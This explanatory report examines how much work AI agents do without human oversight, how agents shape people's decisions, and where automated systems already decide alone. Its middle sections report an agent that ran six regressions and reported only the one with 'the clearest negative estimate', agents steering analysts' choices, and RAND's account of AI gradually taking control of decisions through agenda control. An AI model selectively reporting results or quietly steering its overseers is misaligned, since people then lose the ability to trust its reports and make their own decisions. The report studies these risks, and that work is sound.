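The heaviest use on record is by AI laboratories' own staff, who pay nothing for it and know the models well. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, studied the company's Codex agent, which is now offered for office work as well as coding. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, because the researchers add up the hours of agents that run at the same time.

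Few people outside OpenAI run many agents at once. In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of outside users never had two running at the same time, whereas 28.6 per cent of users inside the company had five or more running at once at some point. Nobody can follow five agents step by step, so those users must have left most of the work unwatched while it was happening, even if they checked it later.

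People outside OpenAI have been asking for bigger pieces of work, however. Johnston and colleagues had a model read a sample of requests from individual account holders and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of users who, at least once in the month, asked for work that would take eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. The estimates are based on the requests alone, so they don't show whether the agent finished the job. Users tended to start with the largest piece and then ask for narrower refinements. The first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of human work.

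Anthropic reports in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

An hour of an agent's time and an hour of a person's may produce very different amounts, so these ratios don't mean that agents do six-sevenths of the company's work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the same report, also says that agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents worked for only a little over one hour of the six.

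The waiting suggests that people are slowing the agents down, and Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Work on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, according to Business Today. Employees probably leave much of the output unread, but the published figures don't show how much.

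### Are agents capable of more autonomy than people give them?

Anthropic concluded from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people could get more from today's agents by stepping in less.

Part of its case is that the longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily over the autumn, with no jump when a new model came out. If the models' abilities had been holding users back, each release should have produced a jump. Steady growth looks more like people learning to trust the models they already had. But Anthropic acknowledges that it could also come from improvements to the software around the model or from a changing mix of users. Longer turns also aren't necessarily more successful.

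Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence because they include success rates. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic released better models during those months. The staff may have intervened only as often as each model required, in which case they were already giving Claude as much autonomy as it could handle in both August and December. Another limitation is that Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

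Anthropic also compares the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This adds little because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the two measures aren't comparable. An agent could use all the autonomy it was capable of and still take only 42 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

There is also evidence that stepping in improves the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports success rates from the January edition of the Economic Index, again as judged by Claude. Through the API, Claude succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent of those that would take over five hours. Its success rate fell to 50 per cent for tasks of around 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that in chat, where users can correct Claude as it goes, the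 rate would fall to 50 per cent at around 19 hours. The gap may exaggerate the value of correction, because people choose which tasks to bring to chat and can break a long one into pieces. Still, it makes it harder to believe that most interventions are unnecessary.

People who work with agents don't seem to think they could hand over everything. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The survey is old by the field's standards, and the engineers would probably give a higher figure now.

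A person may also have good reasons to limit an agent that would usually succeed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they cared about whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An agent that would get 95 per cent of refunds right unaided has unused autonomy in one sense, but the shop may still want a person to approve large refunds if it can't get the money back.

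The same practitioners said that time and fatigue affected how closely they monitored an agent. This points to the opposite problem, in which people give an agent more freedom than they would if they thought about it. The supervisor who approved ten refunds unread may have done this. A company could easily give agents too little autonomy in some of its work and too much in the rest, and an average across all the work would not show either problem.

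The best-supported part of Anthropic's claim is that ability alone doesn't determine an agent's autonomy. Default settings also matter, and the same family of models gets more latitude in one product than in another. But nobody has shown that agents would do good work with the extra freedom. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning similar users to stricter or looser permission settings and comparing the finished work, including mistakes discovered later.

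### Why there is no figure for all work

The share of work that agents do unsupervised is the amount that nobody checked before, during or after it was done, divided by the total amount of work in the same unit. No study provides either number.

The most independent use is often missing from the data. Anthropic's turn lengths cover only interactive sessions in Claude Code, and Johnston and colleagues leave out Codex runs that a script launches in a batch. If a company has an agent process 10,000 invoices overnight, that work could therefore be missing from both sets of running times. The six-to-one ratio at Anthropic also includes only interactive agents, although the company has autonomous ones too.

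Each laboratory can see only its own customers. If an organisation uses Claude for coding, Codex for spreadsheets and a Chinese model for customer service, two vendors' statistics each include part of its use, and the published literature hardly covers the third part. *How are AI agents used?* notes that existing studies concentrate on American platforms, and that there is little evidence on how commonly agents have tools that can act on the world rather than only read from it.

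Later review also changes the figure. The shop's supervisor left 95 of the day's 100 refunds unread. If the accounts department checks a random fifth of all the refunds on Friday, the share that nobody looks at falls to about 76 per cent, but the vendor's log stays the same.

The studies also lack a common unit. They count turns, tool calls, steps, conversations and hours of running time, none of which corresponds to a fixed amount of work. One tool call may correct a spelling mistake and the next may put a new version of a website online. Economists usually solve this problem by using prices or wages, but nobody pays agents wages, and the fee for running a model reflects the computing it needs more than the value of the result.

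An organisation that uses agents is best placed to measure how much they do without a person stepping in, because it can combine the agents' logs with its own records of who reviewed what. Even there, the people involved may not know how much the agents do unsupervised. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at one software company between July and September 2026. Ten people answered a question about whether AI carried out actions for them and under what control. One said it acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it took no actions, and four were unsure.

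## Who makes the decisions when a person works with an agent?

In transcripts of coding sessions, people usually appear to decide what to do, and the agent appears to decide how to do it. But some decisions credited to people may not really be their own. In an experiment published in October 2026, a coin flip determined which method an agent favoured, and the professional analysts working with the agent mostly chose that method.

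### Planning and execution

Anthropic's June 2026 study of coding covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model credited each planning decision (what to do) and each execution decision (how to do it) to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a session and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

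Suppose the owner of the refund shop asks a coding agent to build a web page for refund claims. She decides that customers must upload a photo of the damaged item and that the page is finished when it works on a phone. The agent decides how to store the photos and name the files. But if she forgets to mention a time limit and the agent makes the page reject claims after 30 days, the agent has made a planning decision too.

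The agent does more between instructions when it makes more of the decisions. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight in sessions where the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

The agent also does more work per prompt for people who know the subject. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can still rate as an expert if she states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices when it gets one wrong. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's.

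Much of that gap arises because novices and experts bring different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9 per cent to the number of actions. The four steps from novice to expert would add about 40 per cent, whereas the number more than doubles in the raw data. The rating is also partly circular, because precise directions count as evidence of expertise and probably let the agent work for longer.

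Still, the experts don't seem to have lost control of their sessions. About 15 per cent of novice sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account, in which a boss needs knowledge to have real authority. The accountant may leave all the code to the agent, but her knowledge of accounting lets her tell when the totals are wrong.

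All these figures depend on how a model labeled transcripts. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, but both models could be wrong about what a person intended. A small study that did not rely on Claude's labels is consistent with the figures. Researchers watched 13 developers work with coding agents, and all 13 kept control of the software's design when adding new features, according to PPC Land's *why expert developers refuse to vibe with ai coding tools*.

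### Do people keep the important work for themselves?

A person could make most of the planning decisions and still hand over the important ones. In spring 2026, Anthropic let the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford University study its usage data to see what work people bring to Claude and what part they keep. According to Anthropic, earlier research suggests that people mostly delegate tasks for which nobody will hold them accountable. But the SALT Lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

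The lab also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations while Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted what it produced instead of using it word for word. The two results are compatible, since someone can delegate the drafting of a letter to a landlord and still decide what it should demand. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the overlap, so consequential conversations in which the person didn't set the direction could make up anywhere from none to a little over a quarter of the total.

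The sample in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) consisted of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 and included nobody on a business plan. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice usually still has to act on it, which gives them another chance to reconsider. An agent that can file a legal document itself may remove that chance.

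The lab chose its own questions and was free to publish whatever it found. But it never saw the conversations, because Claude read them all and answered the questions. Anthropic warns that when a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even if it has little evidence. The lab's independence therefore lies more in choosing the questions than in checking Claude's answers.

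### An experiment with assigned preferences

A transcript can show which option a user chose, but not what she would have chosen if the agent had recommended another. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial for Anthropic to find this out (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

They recruited analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8. Their job was to assess an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it to all members or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the four choices of method they had to make on the way:

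- measure productivity by crop yield per hectare, or by yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time;
- assess the programme across the whole membership, or only for the farms that enrolled;
- give every farm equal weight, or weight farms by how much they produce.

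Each option was defensible. For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. Nobody told the analysts about this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side, without misrepresenting the data, and drop the position if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured in 86 per cent of the decisions about method. They agreed with it most often on how to measure productivity (92 per cent) and least often on which farms to cover (81 per cent), according to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an Obozrevatel news report on the trial.

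If the agent had had no influence, agreement would have been about 50 per cent, because an analyst with a fixed view would match a coin flip half the time. We can use this to estimate how many decisions the agent actually changed. Let *c* be the share of decisions that would go whichever way the agent leaned, and suppose that nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the agent suggests. Then:

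agreement = *c* + (1 − *c*)/2

With agreement at 86 per cent, *c* is 72 per cent. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless of what the agent chose, and agreed with it half the time by chance. The effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report is also 72 percentage points.

Some analysts had chosen an option before they heard the agent's view. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them, which suggests that few would have changed their minds anyway. These figures come from the news agency Mediafax.

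### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence over the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. In the main statistical model, the estimated effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that a simpler analysis gave a p-value of 0.037, but both tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the direction the agent favoured. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values. The trial was too small to settle whether the agent's last piece of advice made a difference.

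According to Obozrevatel, the researchers think the agent had a weaker effect on the final recommendation because the analysts already had their results and the brief gave them a threshold, an improvement in productivity of 3 to 4 per cent. But those results depended on the four earlier choices, so the agent may not have needed to influence the recommendation directly. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that knowing only which methods the agent favoured was enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis uses at most 50 recommendations and the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It is still plausible that an agent can affect what people conclude by influencing what they measure.

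The final recommendation is the wrong decision for a manager to focus on, even though knowing that her analysts weighed it carefully might reasonably reassure her.

### Were the analysts deferring, or persuaded?

TecnoAndroid objects that someone who accepts a good argument has not obviously given up any independence. The objection is serious because the experiment was designed so that both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly, so no analyst made a mistake by agreeing. Perhaps they responded as a sensible person would to a well-informed colleague.

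Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along, but the analysts' later accounts suggest that they didn't notice the influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when asked to justify them, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as the rest.

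People did this long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the professionals largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

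I think the objection holds for each analyst but not for the group. An analyst who can give a sound reason for weighting farms by production has made a respectable decision. But she would probably have given an equally sound reason for treating all farms alike if the coin had landed the other way. An employer who asks five analysts for their views wants five judgements. If all five use agents that lean the same way, their reports reflect something closer to one judgement. Mediafax reports that the researchers have a similar worry about scientists and policy teams who all rely on models with the same preferences.

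### How far the result applies elsewhere

The trial covered one task, one profession and one model. The cooperative was fictional, so the decisions affected no real farms. The researchers also strengthened the agent's leans to measure their effect, and an ordinary agent may push less. The 72 per cent figure does not apply directly to the planning decisions in Anthropic's coding study, because many people who open Claude Code already know what they want and never discuss some of their planning decisions with the agent.

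Ordinary agents may still be biased by their training or instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents were given opposing beliefs and then analysed the same data on the same question. In four fields, including public health and political science, they reported different and often opposing conclusions. They explored many analyses and tended to report ones that suited the belief they had been given. Agents may be getting harder to steer in this way, since *Inference after coding agents* (2026) finds that the latest coding agents resist it better.

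The trial also doesn't show that the analysts would have done better alone. Eleven others chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who had one, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. Because they chose to work alone and were less experienced on average, we can't attribute the whole difference to the agent. But a firm that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might well get worse analysis.

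The researchers suggest having the agent argue both sides, asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own, and fixing in advance which decisions people must make themselves. The switching rates offer some support for asking the expert first. Analysts who had already taken a side held to it 40 per cent of the time when the agent opposed them, well above the overall rate. However, they may have spoken up early because they were already more certain, and most still gave way.

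### Three ways to lose a decision

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how people could gradually lose control of decisions. Boudreaux describes three mechanisms in the Homeland Security Newswire interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*

*Disenfranchisement*, the plainest, means removing people from a decision by automating it. For example, no person takes part when the refund agent decides small claims.

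In *AI enfranchisement*, an AI system in effect becomes a member of the group that decides. Suppose two managers and an AI system each have one vote on whether to hire a candidate. The system has a third of the votes, but it settles every case where the managers disagree. If they disagree about 30 per cent of candidates, it decides those cases, which are probably the difficult ones.

Boudreaux considers *agenda control* the most subtle, where the AI system has no vote but shapes which options people see. The refund agent might send the supervisor a claim and ask her to pay or refuse. If she never learns that the shop could send a replacement, she can read every claim carefully, make every choice herself and still miss the option she would have preferred.

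Agenda control can be hard to distinguish from ordinary help. A shop owner who asks an agent to find a supplier would rather get a list of three than read about all 40 candidates. If the agent picked the three without regard to her preferences, the chance that her favourite is among them would be 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent. If it ranks suppliers exactly as she would, the chance is 100 per cent. To tell which of these is closer to the truth, she would have to look at some of the 37 suppliers that the agent left out.

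Coding agents already write lists of this kind. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason is to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then makes a planning decision, but only among the options Claude listed. In the farm experiment, the agent argued for one option but did not conceal the other. An agent that left options out would presumably have at least as much influence, though the experiment didn't test this.

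Boudreaux worries that each step in delegating decisions may make sense, while thousands of such steps together leave nobody really deciding. He proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the system handles. All three are worth recording, but the override rate is a poor way to detect agenda control, because nobody overrides a recommendation in favour of an option they have never heard of. The rate can also fall for good reasons, such as better recommendations, or bad ones, such as a tired supervisor.

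Boudreaux and Moon offer a model of what could happen. It doesn't measure how often people lose decisions in these ways today.

### Why a count of decisions misleads

Anthropic counts all decisions of the same type equally, so the user's overall share depends on how finely the model that reads the transcript divides the work. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user at the average rates makes 7 of the first and 8 of the second, or 30 per cent of all 50. If the model groups the same execution work into 10 larger decisions, the user makes 9 of 20, or 45 per cent. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by reporting planning and execution separately, but grouping can also change the percentage within either category.

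Decisions also differ in importance. One way to allow for this is to give each decision *i* a weight *w*, according to how much the result would change if it went the other way:

person's share = (sum of *w* for the decisions the person made) / (sum of *w* for all decisions)

Suppose that one of the 50 decisions, whether to store customers' card details, matters as much as the other 49 put together. If the user made that decision and 14 others, her share weighted by importance is 64 per cent. If the agent made it and she made 15 of the others, her weighted share is 15 per cent. In both cases she made 30 per cent of the decisions by simple count.

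A choice that looks technical can largely determine what a study finds. In *Inference after coding agents*, an agent analysed survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. It ran the same regression on six different measures of support and reported only the one about government responsibility for the unemployed. The agent wrote in its logs that it chose this measure because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The result had a p-value of 0.0123, which looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know about the other five. But if immigration had no effect on any of the six, and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. In a list of everything the agent did, the choice of measure might be one of dozens of items, including trivial ones such as naming a file.

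Some decisions don't appear on the list. If the agent weights farms by production because that seems obvious, and neither party mentions it, whoever reads the transcript may not notice that there was a choice. Turner warns that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered. He suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

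Agents also make it cheaper to find out which decisions matter. Few employers would pay a person to redo an analysis 16 times, once for each combination of the four choices about the farms. An agent could do it quickly and show how much each choice changes the estimated benefit. If weighting by production raises the estimate from 2 per cent to 5, past the threshold for extending the programme, the analyst knows to make that choice herself, preferably before the agent recommends an answer.

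## Where do learned systems already decide in place of people?

In the farm experiment, the agent argued for a method and an analyst chose. In some businesses, computer systems settle cases without a person seeing them. Online platforms in the EU reported about 1.6 billion fully automated decisions in six months of 2026, and the American company Upstart arranges nine in ten of its loans without involving its staff. People still write the rules and deal with cases that the systems can't handle. In a large hiring experiment, by contrast, an AI conducted job interviews but recruiters made the decisions.

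### Content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that restrict a post, product listing or account to give the user a statement of reasons and file it in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43 per cent of the decisions, about nine million a day, as fully automated. Some of these decisions may not have involved learned systems, since a filter that uses a fixed list of banned words would also count as fully automated.

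Most of the decisions probably have little to do with social media posts. According to the dashboard *EU DSA*, a few marketplaces dominate the database, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025. If those platforms still file at that rate, they account for about a sixth of the total. The overall automated share could then be 43 per cent whether they automated all of their decisions or none.

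The platforms report these shares themselves, and their reports sometimes conflict. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded the corresponding decisions in the database as not fully automated. New EU templates were meant to make the two sources comparable, but all eight platforms still had problems with consistency and completeness.

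People at the platforms decide what to prohibit. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People also take part in appeals, which EU law doesn't let platforms settle by automated means alone. Over two years, users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. That reversal rate is not an error rate for automated moderation, because people made some of the original decisions and users are more likely to contest bad ones. The figures also omit harmful posts that a system checked and wrongly left up, since platforms file a statement only when they restrict something.

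Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. But Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, reports that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs for an independent review.

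### Consumer loans

Upstart uses AI models to assess borrowers and price loans funded mostly by banks, credit unions and investors. Its models also verify income and identity and look for fraud. In the first half of 2026, 91 per cent of loans on its platform were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart", according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator.

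That figure is a share of loans, and the share of applications decided without staff could differ. Suppose 1,000 people apply. The system rejects 500 and approves 300 alone, and staff examine the other 200 and approve 30. Then 91 per cent of the 330 loans are fully automated, compared with 80 per cent of the decisions on applications. The filing also covers only Upstart's own staff, so it doesn't rule out a check by someone at a bank.

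The funders of loans made through Upstart's platform decide how much risk to take and what return to aim for. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61 per cent of the loans by value, lending partners such as banks kept or bought 31 per cent, and Upstart held 8 per cent. Most of the loss from a bad lending decision therefore falls on funders other than Upstart, whose model made the decision.

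Automation has gone less far in loans secured on a home. Upstart's system automatically approved fewer than 1 per cent of these in June 2025 and 20 per cent in October, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Between those months, the company added data that let it automatically verify more properties and existing claims on them. The main obstacle seems to have been establishing facts about the house, a task that may have little to do with how well a model judges the borrower.

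It can take years to find out that a lending decision was bad. At the end of June 2026, Upstart forecast that its personal loans from five quarters of 2023 and 2024, excluding its smallest loans, would return less than it had targeted when it arranged them. The company says that its models don't predict some factors that affect repayment, such as changes in the wider economy. Each loan puts a limited sum at risk, but an economic change that the models missed can affect thousands of loans at once.

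### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The passenger chooses the destination, Waymo's staff choose where and when the service operates, and the car makes the driving decisions. When it's unclear how to proceed, for example around a blocked road, the car can send a question to remote staff. They answer or suggest a path, but the car still does the driving. Waymo's count of driverless miles therefore includes some on which staff helped, but doesn't show how often they did.

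Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. However, Waymo had an interest in the result, and the human estimates rely on incomplete crash records. The mileage was also too small to compare deaths. The American rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect fewer than one death over that distance even if the cars were no safer than human drivers.

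Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo said that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that the responses came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

### Customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled about 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. The assistant handled requests such as refunds and returns, and people took the rest. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, settled queries in under two minutes instead of 11, and cut the number of customers coming back about the same problem by a quarter.

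In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept its AI assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

All these figures come from Klarna, and the assistant's share of chats can overstate its share of the work. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats, but if the remaining third would each take a person three times as long on average, it was doing about 40 per cent of the work. The episode shows that a company can have plenty of quick feedback and still miss a problem. Klarna's early measures of speed and repeat queries looked good, but its chief executive later concluded that the service wasn't good enough.

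### Job interviews in which people kept the decision

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI system that interviewed job applicants while people still made the hiring decisions. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: 40,103 to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

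The AI agent told applicants that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether the applicant qualified for an offer.

| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
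|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews led to about one more job offer per 100 applications, a 12 per cent increase. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the workers hired through them were no less productive. Given a choice, 78 per cent of applicants chose the AI interviewer, though the AI agent itself called those who didn't answer the invitation in time to ask which they wanted.

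The AI agent seems to have gathered more information than the recruiters did. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of theirs. This may be partly because the recruiters were also making decisions as they interviewed. They ended about 25 per cent of their interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough, in effect rejecting the applicant. The AI agent did so in about 7 per cent of its interviews. It usually carried on, which left more of the decision to the recruiter who reviewed the interview.

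Recruiters gave higher scores to interviews by the AI agent than to those by a recruiter, but when deciding on an offer they relied less on those scores and more on the language test. They also took longer to decide after these interviews. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with the AI agent and 2.6 with a recruiter. This delay outweighed the time saved in scheduling, so the whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI agent and 19 with a recruiter, although that difference was only marginally significant.

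The experiment is large, and Jabarian and Henkel registered their plan in advance, but there are reasons for some caution. PSG supplied the data, and after the study Jabarian took an unpaid post there as Chief AI Economist. The AI agent had technical trouble in 7 per cent of its interviews, and 5 per cent ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks today's voice agents are probably best suited to structured jobs that attract many applicants. Since recruiters made every offer, the experiment didn't test whether the AI agent would have hired well on its own.

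### What the automated cases have in common

One might expect systems to decide alone where the choice is narrow, feedback is fast, decisions are numerous, each mistake does limited harm, and anyone affected can appeal. The examples in this section give more evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

Moderation and lending involve *narrow choices*. A platform picks from a short list of restrictions, and a lending model approves or refuses a loan and sets its price. Driving involves a much wider range of situations, although Waymo limits them by choosing where its cars operate. The firm left the hiring decision to people, even though it was about as narrow as any of these. Recruiters only had to judge whether each applicant was above a quality bar.

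The *fast feedback* condition fits the four automated cases less well. Upstart automates nine loans in ten and may wait years to learn how they turn out, while the recruitment firm could see within weeks whether someone had stayed in the job. A moderation system may never get feedback on a harmful post it left up. Pricing algorithms, which record a profit after each sale, fit this condition much better than any of the four.

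All the cases, including the job interviews, have *high volume*. Volume makes automation worth paying for because a company can spread the cost of building a system over many decisions. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI agent would break even after about 8,500 interviews at Philippine wages, assuming a fixed cost of $10,000 and their lowest price for the agent. But high volume doesn't improve a system's decisions, and it multiplies its mistakes.

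Mistakenly deleting a product listing does limited harm, and so, usually, does a bad decision on a small loan. A taxi can kill someone, so Waymo's case for letting the car decide rests on evidence that serious crashes are rarer than with human drivers. Apparently, a system that can cause severe harm can still be allowed to decide if the company can measure how often it causes harm and the rate is low enough.

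In all four automated cases, some difficult cases can reach a person. In moderation this happens after the decision, when a user appeals. An appeal can restore a deleted post, but it couldn't undo a collision. Upstart's staff handle some loans before approval, Waymo's remote staff answer questions during a trip, and Klarna decided that customers must always be able to ask for a person. High volume and the ability to reach a person are the conditions that best fit the four cases. The power cut in San Francisco shows that the number of cases needing a person at the same time also matters.

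Four cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly when all four involve automation. The job interviews are a useful comparison because people still made the decision even though most of the conditions were met. The firm could presumably have let the AI agent apply the quality bar as well. Conditions like these may show where automation is practical, but companies also consider what customers will accept and what the law allows.

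### Replacing a decision or making a new one

A system can decide millions of cases without replacing that many human decisions, because people may never have reviewed some of those cases. If moderators spent 30 seconds on each of the nine million automated decisions a day in the EU database, platforms would need about 9,500 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Platforms would probably leave many of those listings and posts unexamined instead. The 43 per cent is therefore not a measure of how much of moderators' work automation has replaced.

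In lending, the new system may have replaced an older formula rather than a person. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* compares its model with a "traditional model" that uses seven inputs, and finds that Upstart's approves 41 per cent more applicants. If so, the traditional model would have refused at least 41 of every 141 people whom Upstart's approves. Upstart built both models, and the comparison doesn't include loan officers, so the figure suggests how many decisions changed, but not how many a person used to make.

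Waymo's cars replace a driver's decisions on any trip the passenger would otherwise have taken by ordinary taxi. The recruitment experiment is the clearest case of replacement, because recruiters conducted the same interviews at the same time with applicants in another group.

A system's mistakes are naturally compared with those the person it replaced would have made or, where nobody decided before, with whatever happened by default. Suppose the refund shop used to pay every claim under £10 without reading it, and 30 of the agent's 85 small claims are under £10. The agent has replaced a person for the other 55 claims, but for these 30 it has replaced automatic approval. If it wrongly refuses two of those 30, two customers are worse off than under the old rule, even if a supervisor would have refused four.

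## Are decisions better when people can overrule the system?

Many organisations let a system recommend a decision and a person overrule it, as the refund shop does for claims above £50, usually on the grounds that the person will catch the system's mistakes. In the best field studies, people who overruled a prediction tool mostly did worse than if they had followed it, though about one judge in ten improved on it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns tools that produce a score or a ranking, which are older and simpler than today's agents.

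### When overruling helps

Suppose the refund agent recommends a decision on 100 large claims and is right about 90 of them. The supervisor disagrees with 20 of its recommendations and reverses them all. If the agent was wrong about eight of those 20, she has corrected eight mistakes and introduced 12, which leaves 86 correct decisions instead of 90. When each decision has only two possible answers, the effect of overruling is:

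change in correct decisions = bad recommendations reversed − good recommendations reversed

The supervisor rejected good advice 12 times and accepted the agent's other two mistakes. Only the rejections left the shop worse off than if the agent had decided alone. The acceptances may also matter when the comparison is with having no agent at all, since she might have got those two claims right if she had never seen a recommendation.

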